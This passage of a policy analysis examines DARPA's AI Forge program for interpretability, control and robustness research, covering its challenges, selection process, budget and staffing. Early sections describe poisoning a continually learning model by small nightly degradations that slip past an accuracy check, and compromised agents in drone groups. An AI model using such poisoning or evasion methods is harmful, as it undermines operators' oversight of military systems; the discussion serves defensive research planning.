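Computer scientists have studied a version of this problem since the early 1980s. If members can send different false messages to different peers, and messages carry no unforgeable signatures, a group can reliably agree only when fewer than a third of its members are compromised. A group of ten drones can therefore tolerate three compromised members. But if all ten run the same model, an attack that compromises one may compromise the rest. DARPA says it wants groups that are "architecturally incapable" of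 being manipulated into causing catastrophic failures, a very high standard given that nobody can guarantee this for a single language model.

When the plan came out, Joe O'Brien of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy hoped for research on interactions between agents. DARPA's version covers agents that an enemy has subverted, but not uncompromised agents that accidentally drive up each other's orders for spare parts.

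Most current models learn little or nothing permanently between rounds of training. DARPA thinks periodic retraining is often too slow for a battlefield and wants models that learn continuously from incoming data. An enemy could then poison a model by controlling some of that data. DARPA acknowledges this danger but says the benefits outweigh the risks. It cites the need for speed but doesn't compare the benefits and risks in any detail.

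Suppose the vehicle-labelling model updates itself every night, and a safety check rejects any update that makes it more than half a percentage point less accurate than the previous version. An enemy who lowers its accuracy by a tenth of a point each night will pass every check, and after 60 days the model will be 6 points less accurate. The army could catch this by testing every update on the original photographs. But if those were taken in summer and it is now winter, a good update may also do worse on them. DARPA wants methods that can distinguish a change in the world from an attack, remove the effects of malicious data without retraining the model from scratch, and prevent slow damage over the system's life.

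An official who has to certify a system also needs to know how well its defences work. DARPA says current evaluations are too ad hoc to show this. It wants a common classification of attacks, uniform measures of performance against attackers who adapt, and testbeds that turn a red team's discoveries into standard tests. The results should be credible enough to support a decision to approve or reject a system. It will be difficult to make such tests both repeatable and realistic, because developers can train their systems to pass a standard test and real attackers will try other methods.

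### Do companies neglect these problems?

DARPA justifies the agenda by arguing that private industry leaves these problems underfunded and underexplored because they have no immediate commercial payoff. NSF made almost the same argument in its announcement. Marge wrote more bluntly in his slides that the market "will not solve this organically". None of them published figures on how much companies spend on the 15 problems.

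The companies' research contradicts the claim in some areas. Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku closely matches the first item on DARPA's interpretability list, and its staff also worked on the poisoning experiments that support DARPA's premise about training data. A company that sells agents to banks will also want to know why an agent went wrong after 200 steps, and will certainly want to prevent it from reading files it shouldn't see.

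The claim is more convincing for problems that depend on military conditions. Few civilian customers need a group of drones that keeps working after an enemy has subverted two of them, or an agent that handles material at several levels of secrecy without mixing the levels. Certification for life-and-death use is in between, since manufacturers of aircraft and medical devices also need it.

Published papers can't show how much a company invests in a subject, because it may produce a striking paper with very little spending or do a lot of work that it never publishes. Philanthropic organisations could also fund this research. Schmidt Sciences, for example, has its own research agenda on misalignment, which includes systems that do well on their training metrics but depart from what people intended when conditions change. DARPA lists much the same failure under "control".

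DARPA responds that AI Forge will complement commercial research, not duplicate it. Universities would do the early, risky work, and companies could then see which directions were worth funding. DARPA calls this research "pre-competitive" and hypothesizes that it will speed up adoption by companies and federal agencies. On its program page, DARPA also tells companies that taking part will strengthen their credibility in national security and let them help shape how people verify AI systems, which are commercial benefits, even if not immediate ones.

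Marge also argues that frontier companies have enormous computing power but a narrow focus, while universities study a wide range of questions with far less computing power. That leaves a gap for ambitious research that needs both breadth and computing power. AI Forge is supposed to fill it by giving university teams access to frontier models and the computers to run them. This is a better reason for the program than neglect by companies, because it applies even to problems they already work on. A university team with good access could check a company's claims about its model, which few outsiders can do now.

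*Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post on the online forum LessWrong that reproduced a letter from Marge, welcomed the program's effort to get government talking with universities and industry. It called this a crucial step towards getting alignment research into government and military use.

### Fifteen problems in one-year projects

AI Forge projects last at most a year. DARPA's Explainable AI program had four years and eleven teams for explanation alone, and the models those teams had to explain were much smaller. The Defense Department describes AI Forge as a $40 million program in its announcement, which The St. Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted as *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*. First-round projects could cost up to $1.5 million each, according to *About AI Forge*, a page by GovSignals, the company that runs the program's online forum. Even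 if the whole $40 million went to projects of that size, it would pay for only 26, or fewer than two for each problem.

A year is long enough for a research group to answer a narrow question, such as whether an automated search can find a planted error in a 200-step log, but not to build a group of agents that nobody can manipulate. DARPA defends the short schedule by saying that AI moves too fast for the usual one, and Marge contrasts AI Forge's six-month cycles with rigid government purchasing that takes years. But DARPA may revise its list of challenges and drop a problem when a team is halfway through its project. A university that loses in one round can try again in another, though its idea must fit the challenges DARPA has published by then.

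The guide also contains no numerical targets. DARPA told SABER's contractors how far to raise their attack score in each experiment, and it told CLARA's teams to make no more errors than the best existing system. For AI Forge, DARPA says it will judge success by new techniques and by a lasting partnership between government and industry, built on shared tools, common standards and verifiable benchmarks. Such a partnership could last for years without anyone being able to find out why an AI system made a particular decision.

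Some of the problems are about inventing ways to measure things, so DARPA can't yet set target scores for them. It could have been more specific about the others. For the supply agent, a target might be to locate a planted error to within five steps in 90 per cent of 200-step runs, using no more than 200 reruns. The numbers would be somewhat arbitrary, but outsiders could tell whether a team had missed them. Teams can still propose their own targets.

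DARPA has since shortened the list. In late August 2026, GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum* still listed 15 challenges and reported that the first round had closed. A later GovSignals page, which gave 23 October as the date for the next schedule, listed nine challenges in four areas for the second round. It also used a new name for CAISI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

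The two remaining interpretability challenges are predicting failures as they emerge and establishing what caused them. Control has three challenges, including a new one on AI systems that carry out research and experiments by themselves. The two robustness challenges are withstanding attackers who adapt and keeping AI secure and available after a compromise or disruption. The evaluation of science produced by AI has moved to a new area, AI Assurance, which also includes showing that a system remains fit for its mission as conditions change.

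Automated explanation, groups of agents and continual learning no longer have their own headings, but teams may be able to work on them under the broader ones, so the shorter list doesn't necessarily mean a narrower agenda. For example, "Predict Emerging Failure" could cover the supply agent's missing date and a poisoned vehicle model, among other problems.

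## How AI Forge selects and funds projects

DARPA usually publishes a call, reads the proposals and signs contracts with the winners. For AI Forge, it works through a nonprofit organisation and a forum of universities instead. Universities in the forum submit short proposals, a council chooses among them, and the winners work for 12 months under a subcontract with the nonprofit.

### Three weeks in June

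DARPA began with a request for information (DARPA-SN-26-80) on 1 June 2026 and gave universities until 22 June to answer. It wanted one response of at most eight pages from each university, authorised by the provost, vice president for research or someone of similar rank, and refused to read responses from individual professors. Research offices therefore had three weeks to find out who on campus did relevant work. The University of Colorado Boulder's research office, for example, asked staff in *NSF-DARPA Request for Information* about their expertise, infrastructure and past results so it could write a single response.

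Much of the request was about contracts. DARPA asked each university whether it had ever signed a subcontract with federal terms within 30 days of being selected. It asked those that hadn't to explain what usually delayed them, such as terms on intellectual property or limits on publication. Delays matter because DARPA revises its list of research problems every six months. If a university's lawyers take five months to agree to a subcontract, its researchers will start work on a problem from the old list just before DARPA publishes a new one.

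DARPA also asked universities to rank interpretability, control and robustness by interest. Its program page includes the number of responses, nearly 130, but not the rankings. The rankings would have shown whether research groups are ready to work on control, the area that had received the least federal funding.

The responses became the forum's first membership list. On 26 August, GovSignals reported that the forum's website listed 129 institutions, all universities or military academies. They included MIT, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley, West Point and smaller institutions such as Dakota State, but not Stanford or Princeton. Northeastern, where NSF funds shared access to the insides of large models, was also listed. Universities can still join, and they don't need an existing federal contract.

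Granted AI (2026), a company that helps researchers find grants, warned in June that AI Forge was easy to mistake for a tentative announcement that might lead to a real call in six to twelve months. It was right about the timing, as the first call had opened and closed by late August. It also described the forum as a permanent venue for federal AI research, which is less certain. DARPA says it wants to build a durable research ecosystem, but it has not promised to keep the forum going after the program ends.

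### From abstract to demonstration

Riverside Research, the nonprofit that administers the forum, runs the competition in these steps:

1. Riverside posts a call to the forum's members.
2. Each interested university emails an abstract of up to five pages. It attaches CVs, an estimate of the resources it needs, a disclosure of existing intellectual property and a letter of endorsement signed by its administration.
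3. Riverside passes the abstracts to the AI Forge Governing Council, which chooses the teams to invite to Pitch Day.
4. The teams present their projects on Pitch Day, in person or online.
5. The Council picks the winners, and Riverside negotiates a subcontract with each university.
6. The winners do 12 months of research and demonstrate the results to the Council.

GovSignals lists no step after the demonstration. A team whose tool finds a planted error in most of the supply agent's 200-step runs would then want to try it on real logs, where nobody planted the error and several small mistakes may have combined. To pay for that, the team would have to win another round or find a different sponsor.

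The Council has most of the power, but GovSignals doesn't name its members. It lists 13 government sponsors, including the Army, Navy, Air Force, Cyber Command and the intelligence agencies' research arm, IARPA, without saying which have seats on the Council. Applicants can expect a technical review, though the public rules don't identify the reviewers. At NSF, other experts in the field assess proposals. Officers who work with AI systems would be good judges of whether a tool is useful, but they might not know whether another laboratory had already tried the method and failed.

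DARPA has held a pitch day before. Its Defense Sciences Office answered applicants' questions about one in October 2025, according to a machine-written summary by the contract-search company Sweetspot. A pitch lets reviewers question a team directly, and a five-page abstract takes much less work than a full proposal. But a good speaker may make a weak plan sound convincing, and universities generally have to pay losing teams' travel costs.

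### One abstract per university

Each university may submit only one abstract per cycle, on one challenge. If Riverside receives several from the same university, the Council considers only the first that meets the requirements. An abstract needs a letter from the university's administration, so a professor can't get ahead of colleagues simply by submitting early.

The limit makes the abstracts quick to read. If all 129 universities listed in August had applied, the Council would have had at most 645 pages of abstracts. But the limit also leaves part of the selection to the universities. If Carnegie Mellon had four good ideas, its administrators would have to drop three before anyone at DARPA or NSF saw them, and they might choose the professor who has brought in the most money. A university with only one researcher in the field would not face this choice.

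Researchers can get around the limit by working with other universities. Each project has one lead investigator, or PI, but can have several co-investigators from different institutions. Co-investigators can appear on any number of abstracts, and their own university can still submit one. A researcher whose idea was not selected by Carnegie Mellon could ask a colleague at Auburn to lead it. As PI, the colleague would have to spend at least 20 per cent of her time on the project, or about one day a week, for the whole year. Co-investigators have no minimum, though reviewers will consider whether they are contributing enough time for the project to succeed.

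National laboratories and federally funded research centres can't take part, even as subcontractors. MIT can apply, for example, but it can't include Lincoln Laboratory, the defence research centre it runs. The rule also excludes university-affiliated research centres, which do long-term work for the Defense Department. Yet in June, DARPA had asked universities to list their agreements with such centres, as a source of engineers for research that needs a lot of computing.

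Excluding these organisations reserves the money for universities, which have fewer ways to get defence funding. It also rules out many of the people who hold security clearances and know how military systems fail. An academic team can learn about convoys from the government sponsors, but someone who has tested a supply system with soldiers would be more likely to notice an unrealistic experiment.

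### Citizens, residents and everyone else

Only US citizens and permanent residents may be lead investigators or co-investigators. In the June request, DARPA expected to apply the same restriction to other key research staff. Under the first call, however, someone on an H-1B visa, for skilled foreign workers, may be a faculty researcher or the technical lead. Foreign students and postdoctoral researchers may also take part.

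A technical lead on a visa still can't present on Pitch Day, because the presenter must be a lead investigator or co-investigator. Someone else has to answer the Council's questions about the method, even if she invented it.

Every participant who isn't a US citizen, including permanent residents, must also file a written justification and a DARPA visitor form with two identity documents. They can be listed in the abstract before DARPA approves them, but they need approval before the pitch phase. If an approval is late, the team may have to prepare its presentation without that person.

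These rules are stricter than those Sweetspot describes for the 2025 pitch day, which non-US people could join if they complied with the regulations. They are less strict than SABER's, which called for managers with security clearances. But SABER's contractors may see classified results, whereas AI Forge projects must qualify as fundamental research, the kind scientists ordinarily publish. The security case for restricting who leads AI Forge projects is therefore weaker, although the government may still want to know who has access to advanced models at its expense.

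### Why $3 million became $1.5 million

DARPA wrote in June that projects would range "from $750K to $3M or higher" and that it expected to make several awards a year. The first cycle then had a cap of $1.5 million per project. DARPA has not explained the difference, but the two figures may not measure the same thing.

The June range described projects over the life of the program, in a notice that offered no money. The cap applied only to the first cycle and covered salaries, student stipends, tuition, travel, subcontractors and overhead. Applicants had to list their computing needs separately and leave the cost out of the main total. DARPA didn't say in June whether its range included computing. If it did, a project with $1.4 million in ordinary costs and $900,000 in computing would total $2.3 million, which is within the June range, and its ordinary costs would still be under the cap.

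DARPA may also have wanted to start with smaller awards. A fixed budget funds twice as many teams at $1.5 million each as at $3 million, which is sensible in a first round, when DARPA doesn't yet know which universities can deliver results in a year. The rules don't prevent it from raising the cap later.

University overhead reduces how much of the $1.5 million cap can be spent on research. If a university adds 55 cents of overhead to each dollar of direct costs, about $970,000 is left for people and travel. At $100,000 each, including benefits and tuition, that pays for fewer than ten students and postdoctoral researchers, before paying the professors. This is still a large team for an academic project, but it has only a year, and recruiting can easily take several months. Groups that already have the right people will therefore have a big advantage.

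### Computing outside the cap

Leaving computing out of the main budget may matter more than the size of the award. DARPA's research agenda repeatedly calls for work on agents that take hundreds of steps, which are expensive to test. In the earlier example, finding the supply agent's lost date took about 160 reruns. If one step costs 20 cents, a full run of 200 steps costs $40 and the whole search costs at most $6,400. A team investigating 250 failures might need up to $1.6 million, more than the cap on all its other costs.

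Projects have no fixed computing limit, but applicants have to give a realistic estimate of what they need and justify it. In the first cycle, they could ask for cloud services or credits to use models, but not for support to run models on their own machines. The public rules don't specify who pays for the computing.

Credits suit only some of DARPA's problems. A researcher can trace a failure from an agent's inputs and actions just by running the agent many times. But repeating Anthropic's experiment of replacing Texas with California inside a model requires changing the model's internal activity, which companies don't normally let customers do. The researcher would probably have to use a model with public weights instead, through a cloud service or Northeastern's shared facility.

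### Who owns the results

In June, DARPA told universities not to respond if they couldn't accept sharing the intellectual property from their projects. The first call asked for permissive open-source licences, which let anyone use and change the software, including in products they sell. DARPA had given the MIT License as an example in June, but the call encouraged teams to use Apache 2.0 and required government approval for alternatives. The two licences are similar, but Apache 2.0 explicitly licenses the contributors' relevant patents to users, so a company that adopts the software is less likely to be sued by the university that wrote it.

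Teams must also disclose intellectual property they bring to the project. Without that rule, a team could release a free tool that works only with a program the university sells.

Open licences suit a program that aims to get new methods into many companies and agencies. A university gives up the chance to sell exclusive rights to a start-up, and a company can use publicly funded work without paying for it. Enemies can also download the work, which is a minor concern for an interpretability tool, but a published defence gives attackers something to study. This objection is weaker than it would be for a fixed filter, because DARPA assumes that attackers will adapt, and a defence that fails as soon as an enemy reads about it wouldn't meet DARPA's goal anyway.

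### The companies are missing from the list

The June announcements gave companies a central part in AI Forge. DARPA promised access to models and computing, and Erwin Gianchandani, who heads technology and innovation at NSF, said the program would link the companies' rapid advances with university talent and with problems that the intelligence agencies had identified.

It is not yet public which companies joined. On 26 August, GovSignals' list of participants had headings for government sponsors and universities but none for companies. DARPA hasn't named the eight companies that attended its January workshop. As of 24 October, its program page still gave reasons for companies to take part, and neither DARPA nor GovSignals had published a pledge of models, computing or staff from any company.

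Some companies may have joined without an announcement, since the first call assumes that somebody will supply cloud computing and model credits. But the government could buy both at the normal price without any company joining the forum. That would be enough for a team that only wants to run agents many times. A partnership could provide much more, such as access to a model's weights or an engineer who knows how the company trained it. DARPA's best argument for AI Forge over an ordinary research grant depends on such arrangements, and the agency hasn't made any public.

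CAISI is probably the body best placed to make them, since it remains the companies' main contact in government under its new name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the work as including "collaborative research" with industry.

Companies could also gain influence over the program. DARPA warned universities in June that it would share their responses with the forum's participants, including national security representatives of frontier AI companies once they joined. The responses name each university's main researchers and describe its facilities, which would interest a company that wants to hire. However, DARPA told universities to leave out confidential material and asked about their capabilities rather than for detailed project ideas.

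It would matter more if companies also helped judge the abstracts. Suppose a team proposes to show that one company's agents lose dates when they shorten their notes. An engineer from that company may know that it fixed the fault last month, and telling the Council would save the government $1.5 million. But if the fault is still there, she has a reason to call the project uninteresting, and an engineer from a rival company has a reason to praise it. The public rules don't specify whether companies have a vote on the Council, or whether a company that lends a model can delay a paper about its faults. Universities would want both points settled before signing a subcontract.

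DARPA hopes university projects will steer companies towards security and reliability. That will be hard unless companies learn of the projects' findings early.

### What was public by late November 2026

The first call for abstracts came after the June responses and closed before the end of August. Granted AI lists 24 August as the deadline. DARPA has not confirmed that date, but it fits a GovSignals report of 27 August that described the first cycle as closed. On 26 August the forum's site showed no open challenges, active projects or published results.

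There is little public information about what happened after that. On 24 October, DARPA's program page had no mention of a Pitch Day or an award. On 25 November, GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* presented the shorter list of challenges for the second cycle, but named no winners from the first and gave no opening date for a second call.

This is weak evidence that no team had won, because neither site was up to date. DARPA's October page still described the forum in the future tense, two months after the forum's first call had closed. In late November, GovSignals was still promising a schedule for 23 October. The Council could have chosen its winners in September without either site mentioning it.

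The subcontracts also make awards harder to find. Because universities sign with Riverside, a search for direct federal contracts in a university's name can miss an AI Forge project. The university may be the first to announce it, perhaps on a department's news page.

If the first teams signed subcontracts in December 2026, they would demonstrate their results around December 2027. GovSignals expects new calls about every six months, so DARPA would probably choose its second group of projects, and perhaps its third, before seeing the first group's results.

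### Compared with an ordinary competition

The Defense Department's usual competition for large university teams is the Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI). In 2026, expert reviewers read 451 short papers, asked for 74 full proposals and chose 20 teams from 57 institutions, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW Picks 20 University Teams for $150M MURI Awards*. DARPA's CLARA program, which combines machine learning with logical proofs, is another comparison.

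| | AI Forge, first cycle | CLARA | MURI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Award | Up to $1.5 million, plus computing | Up to $2 million, including computing | About $7.5 million on average |
| Length | 12 months | Up to 24 months | 5 years |
| Average per year | Up to $1.5 million | Up to $1 million | About $1.5 million |
| Application | Abstract, then a pitch | Proposal | Short paper, then a full proposal |

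A typical MURI team gets about as much per year as the largest AI Forge project, but for five years. That is long enough to train a doctoral student or to abandon an approach that fails in the second year. MURI's sponsors can stop funding a team that makes no progress before the five years are up.

Applicants to AI Forge may be no more likely to win funding than applicants to MURI. About 4 per cent of the short papers submitted to MURI led to an award. If all 129 universities applied to AI Forge and the Council chose six, the rate would be just under 5 per cent. However, an unsuccessful AI Forge applicant loses less, because the abstract is short and another call should follow in about six months.

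DARPA hasn't yet shown that the forum is faster than its ordinary process. It planned to make CLARA's awards 126 days after publishing the call. If Riverside posted AI Forge's first call at the beginning of July, it would have had to sign subcontracts by 4 November to match that. AI Forge could easily be faster than SABER, which took almost 11 months from call to contract, but SABER's applicants had to plan exercises with real vehicles and clear their staff for secret work.

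Researchers whose universities don't select them have other options at DARPA. DARPA's *Defense Sciences Office (DSO) Office-wide BAA* (2026) invites abstracts and proposals at any time between 28 August 2026 and 27 August 2027. It limits submissions per lead investigator, so professors don't have to compete with others at their university for a place. However, the office looks for ideas outside DARPA's current programs and may reject one that closely resembles an AI Forge challenge.

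The forum best suits groups that already have staff and mainly need access to expensive models. It is a poor fit for research that first requires new theory, including much of the work on interpretability, the White House's main concern.

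## Money and staff behind the program

The $40 million figure for AI Forge comes from a list of science initiatives that the Defense Department published on 8 October 2026, the day of a White House summit on science. In the text The St Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted, the Department announced a memorandum of understanding with NSF and named three initial areas of joint interest: X-Labs, independent research teams that NSF pays as they reach agreed milestones; NSF's network of programmable cloud laboratories, where scientists run automated experiments remotely; and "AI Forge ($40 million)".

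### Planned, appropriated or obligated

A memorandum of understanding normally records what two agencies intend to do together, without committing either to pay for it. Under this one, the Department and NSF "may identify" joint workshops, pilot projects and other work that their priorities and available resources allow. If NSF wanted to pay part of AI Forge's costs through DARPA, the agencies would normally sign a separate agreement to transfer the money.

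The Department is dedicating $200 million to the cloud laboratories from fiscal year 2028, through the Future Years Defense Program, its five-year spending plan. Congress still has to approve that money. For AI Forge, by contrast, the Department did not say who would pay or over what period. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Plans Research Talent Exchange With DOE’s Genesis Mission* describes AI Forge as a $40 million initiative. That is the natural reading of the Department's figure, but it could also mean one year's spending, or only the Department's share.

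The public record doesn't show who will pay the $40 million, over how many years, or whether the sum is planned, appropriated or obligated. "Planned" is the safest description, because DARPA expects to choose projects about every six months, and an agency rarely makes a binding commitment to pay for projects that nobody has proposed yet.

DARPA may still have obligated some of the money by funding its agreement with Riverside Research, the nonprofit that runs the competition. If, for example, that agreement had a ceiling of $40 million and DARPA put in $8 million for the first cycle, a spending database would show an $8 million obligation to Riverside, perhaps under a description that doesn't mention AI Forge.

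Congress approves DARPA's research money in broad categories, and DARPA explains in a budget justification how it plans to divide each category among its programs. The Department didn't tie AI Forge to a line of the fiscal 2027 request when it announced the agreement, and DARPA gives no budget on its program page. A line for AI Forge in that request would be good evidence that DARPA planned to fund it, but the lack of one wouldn't show that the program had no money, because a program of this size can share a line with others. Defence research money also stays available for two years, so DARPA could use fiscal 2026 funds for projects that begin as late as September 2027.

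NSF's ability to contribute was uncertain while the agencies were designing AI Forge. The White House asked Congress to cut NSF's budget from about $9.1 billion to $3.9 billion for fiscal 2026, so NSF's managers had to plan for the possible loss of more than half their budget. Congress refused and gave NSF $8.75 billion in January 2026, the month of the AI Forge workshop. NSF could pay the whole $40 million with less than half of 1 per cent of that.

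### How many projects it buys

At $750,000 to $3 million per project, the range DARPA gave in June, $40 million would pay for between 13 and 53 projects, before the cost of running the competition and of computing, neither of which is public. Suppose administration takes 10 per cent of the $40 million and each project needs $500,000 of computing on top of its award:

| Award per project | Projects if all the money goes to awards | After 10 per cent for administration | If the money must also cover computing |
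|---|---|---|---|
| $750,000 | 53 | 48 | 28 |
| $1.5 million (first-cycle cap) | 26 | 24 | 18 |
| $3 million | 13 | 12 | 10 |

Some projects would need much more computing. In the earlier example, a team that investigated 250 failures of the supply agent could spend up to $1.6 million on computing. With a $1.5 million award, each such project would cost $3.1 million, and the money left after administration would pay for only 11. DARPA could fund 24 without new money from Congress if companies donated the computing.

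If DARPA spread 18 projects over three years, with a round every six months, it would choose three teams per round. At least six of the second cycle's nine challenges would then get no new project in each round. If all 129 universities on the forum's August list applied, about 2 per cent would win in each round. Choosing nine teams per round instead would use up the money in a year.

The budget would also pay for few researchers. A $1.5 million award supports about nine students and postdoctoral researchers for a year, so eighteen projects would employ about 160 people for a year each, or just over 50 at a time if DARPA spread the projects over three years. Those 50 would have to cover interpretability, control, robustness and the new area of AI Assurance.

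### Compared with other programs

AI Forge is an ordinary program by DARPA's standards. The agency has said it runs about 250 programs at once, so its fiscal 2027 request of $5.039 billion averages roughly $20 million per program. AI Forge's $40 million, spread over three years, would be about $13 million a year. If DARPA spent it all in fiscal 2027, that would be about 0.8 per cent of the request.

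The other two areas in the agreement have much more funding. NSF announced $1.5 billion for X-Labs over the next decade and is putting $400 million into 20 programmable laboratories over four years.

| Program | Total | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-Labs | $1.5 billion | 10 years | $150 million |
| Programmable cloud laboratories | $400 million | 4 years | $100 million |
| AI Forge | $40 million | Not stated | $13 million if it lasts 3 years |

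The Defense Department has listed $40 million in total for AI Forge, as much as two programmable laboratories would cost on average. Its own $200 million for the laboratories would also come to $40 million a year if spread evenly over five years.

These ratios somewhat exaggerate the difference in priority, because a laboratory needs robots and instruments, while a team that studies language models can do a good deal with a few people and some rented computers. Building large models costs much more. NSF is contributing $75 million, and NVIDIA $77 million, to one project in which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) will build fully open models for American scientists. That is almost four times the AI Forge figure.

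The Ai2 project could still help AI Forge, because its models will be easier to study than commercial ones. Anyone can download the weights, and Ai2 usually publishes its training data, so a team that finds a fault in a model could search the data for the cause. The models will also be free, so the $40 million understates government spending on what interpretability researchers need.

The closest match abroad is the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which funds research on keeping AI systems safe and under control. It opened in July 2025 with £15 million and had grown to about £27 million (around $36 million) for some 60 projects by February 2026. The total is nearly as much as AI Forge's, but the average project gets about $600,000, well under half of AI Forge's first-cycle cap. Smaller grants let more groups try an idea, while DARPA's can pay for a larger team to build and demonstrate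 a tool within a year.

Philanthropic grants can be smaller still. Foresight Institute, an American nonprofit, offers between $4.5 million and $5.5 million in its *Request for Proposals*, or about an eighth of the AI Forge figure. Its topics overlap only loosely with DARPA's. One is the use of language models to judge whether scientific findings are reliable, which resembles the AI Forge challenge on evaluating science produced by AI. Grants typically range from $30,000 to $100,000, according to the institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, so one AI Forge project at the cap could cost as much as 15 to 50 of them. A grant of that size can support one researcher for a few months, but it wouldn't pay for a team to rerun a 200-step agent thousands of times. The institute aims to decide within eight weeks of each quarterly deadline.

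### Company computing went elsewhere

On the day the Defense Department published the $40 million figure, eleven companies pledged $2.4 billion in computing credits and AI tools to another federal program, the Energy Department's Genesis Mission. The mission uses AI to speed up scientific research. The American Institute of Physics' science policy newsletter, *The Week of Oct 12, 2026* (2026), lists $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI among the pledges.

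OpenAI's pledge alone is five times the size of AI Forge. If companies gave DARPA 1 per cent of what they promised the Energy Department, that would be $24 million, or $1 million of computing for each of 24 projects. They could probably afford it, especially since a company may count credits at the price it charges customers, and the credits cost it less than that if some of its computers would otherwise be idle.

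Companies may still be less keen to help AI Forge. A company gets good publicity if a chemist discovers a drug with its model, but it has less reason to donate credits for a university paper on why the model made a mistake, such as sending blood plasma to the wrong base. DARPA offers companies more credibility in national security, but a company that already has its models on the Department's classified networks may not feel it needs more.

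### The people running AI Forge

Matthew Marge manages AI Forge at DARPA and represents it publicly. He signed the June letter to universities reproduced in *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*. In it he described what he had believed "since the conception of this program", so he was probably involved from the start. GovSignals tells applicants to name him as the DARPA contact on visitor forms.

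DARPA normally puts one manager in charge of a program. In recent years the agency has had about 220 government employees, nearly 100 of them program managers, for about 250 programs. Contractors such as Riverside Research and GovSignals do much of the administration.

Contractors can do less to meet the need for expert judgement. If 129 universities each submit an abstract and three reviewers spend an hour on each one, the reading takes 387 hours, or almost ten weeks of full-time work. The government also has to revise its research challenges every six months, question the teams that reach Pitch Day and follow the projects under way. Neither DARPA nor GovSignals says how many people do this work.

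The Department's October announcement included several programs to train more scientists for government, but none specifically for AI Forge. Its SMART scholarship program took on more than 750 students this year, who agree to work for the Department for as many years as it funds their studies. The Energy Department announced a $100 million fellowship for four-year PhDs that combine AI with science or engineering, according to AIP. That is two and a half times the AI Forge figure. Four years also suits someone learning to do interpretability research much better than a 12-month project. Graduates might later work on AI Forge, but not in time for its first few rounds.

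### NSF's losses

Erwin Gianchandani, NSF's head of technology and innovation, spoke for AI Forge at its launch, but that doesn't show who at NSF works on it day to day. In February 2025, NSF dismissed 168 people, about a tenth of its workforce, and it reinstated about half of them in March. Its director, Sethuraman Panchanathan, resigned in April.

More than 16 months later, NSF still had no permanent director. Stone, the official "Performing the Duties of the Director", set out the agency's plans in *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science* (2026).

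These figures cover the whole agency and don't show that AI Forge lost anyone, since the dismissals came before the White House published its plan. They matter because NSF's staff may help AI Forge more than NSF's money does. A program officer who has read hundreds of machine learning proposals knows the field in a way that military officers may not, and DARPA can't easily buy that knowledge from a contractor.

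NSF's remaining staff also have other priorities. Stone listed using AI to accelerate discovery among the agency's main aims, and NSF has encouraged researchers to align their proposals with the Genesis Mission. Interpretability researchers might qualify, because biologists need to know whether to trust a model that proposes a new protein. But they would have to present their work as a way of helping biologists, while researchers who build protein models already fit the call.

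### What CAISI has contributed

CAISI is a small organisation. Congress provided up to $10 million for its predecessor, the AI Safety Institute, in fiscal 2024, a quarter of the figure now attached to AI Forge. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025. That month, news outlets reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 recent hires, including many at the institute. The cut that followed in March affected only about 70 people across all of NIST. These figures don't show how many people CAISI employs now or how many of them work on AI Forge.

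CAISI has a small documented role in the program. DARPA says it developed AI Forge jointly with NSF, and describes CAISI as a close collaborator. In his letter, Marge called the program the "DARPA-NSF-CAISI AI Forge Program". GovSignals lists CAISI among the government sponsors, and CAISI's parent agency, NIST, attended the January workshop. The three agencies haven't publicly identified any test CAISI built for AI Forge, project it reviewed or money it contributed. CAISI may have given useful advice in meetings that have no public record. The White House asked only that CAISI collaborate, so this limited role satisfies the plan's wording.

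CAISI would be well suited to checking the projects' results. If a team claimed that its tool finds the step at which an agent went wrong, CAISI could plant errors in 50 logs the team had never seen and count how many the tool located. If each test took two people three months, checking 18 projects would take nine years of staff time, or three full-time employees for three years. That is feasible, but CAISI also has to evaluate new American and foreign models, which may be more urgent. CAISI could also contribute to the new AI Assurance area that GovSignals lists for the second cycle, because it is close to the measurement work the centre already does.

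### A low priority or a sensible pilot

A critic could reasonably take the $40 million as a sign that the government doesn't consider this research very important. The sum is a tenth of what NSF is putting into programmable laboratories, and the Department announced it without naming a funder or a date. The Human Genome Project, which the Institute for Progress had cited as a model, cost roughly $3 billion, or 75 times as much.

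DARPA's defenders can answer that a new kind of program should start small. Nobody yet knows whether universities can sign a subcontract, recruit a team and produce a useful tool in the time allowed. If they can't, DARPA will have spent little to find out. It could increase the budget later, as NSF did with its cloud laboratories. Defenders can also argue that the government shouldn't pay for computers and models it could borrow from companies.

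The size of the budget fits both accounts. The pilot account would be more convincing if DARPA had said what result would justify a larger program, for example by promising to seek $40 million a year if at least a third of the first round's tools worked on real mission logs. The argument about borrowed computers depends on pledges that no company has publicly made to AI Forge. The Energy Department's success in getting pledges for the Genesis Mission makes them look achievable, but it also means the companies have already promised a great deal elsewhere.

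In the October announcement, the Department said that the amount an agency commits or spends is useful for financial oversight but inadequate for judging research results. It is developing measures of outcomes for its own laboratories and the research centres it sponsors, beginning with a limited trial, but not for AI Forge's university projects. On the day of the Department's announcement, NSF announced an Office of Metascience to study how scientists respond to new ways of reviewing and funding research. The office could usefully study AI Forge's five-page abstracts and Pitch Day.

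The fiscal 2029 budget request is probably the first that could draw on the projects' results. The White House normally sends Congress its request in February, so the fiscal 2028 request is due in early 2027, well before the first teams finish their 12 months of work.

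## The research strategy and the hackathon

The Action Plan's other two actions on interpretability, control and robustness needed far less money than AI Forge. OSTP could write a research strategy with its existing staff, and a hackathon for a few hundred academics would probably cost a small fraction of $40 million. Yet by late November 2026 there was no public sign that either action had been taken.

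### What a strategic plan does

The National AI R&D Strategic Plan describes the AI research the federal government wants to support over several years. According to NITRD, the federal program that coordinates computing research, the National Science and Technology Council (a White House body that OSTP manages) prepares research strategies and coordinates them across agencies.

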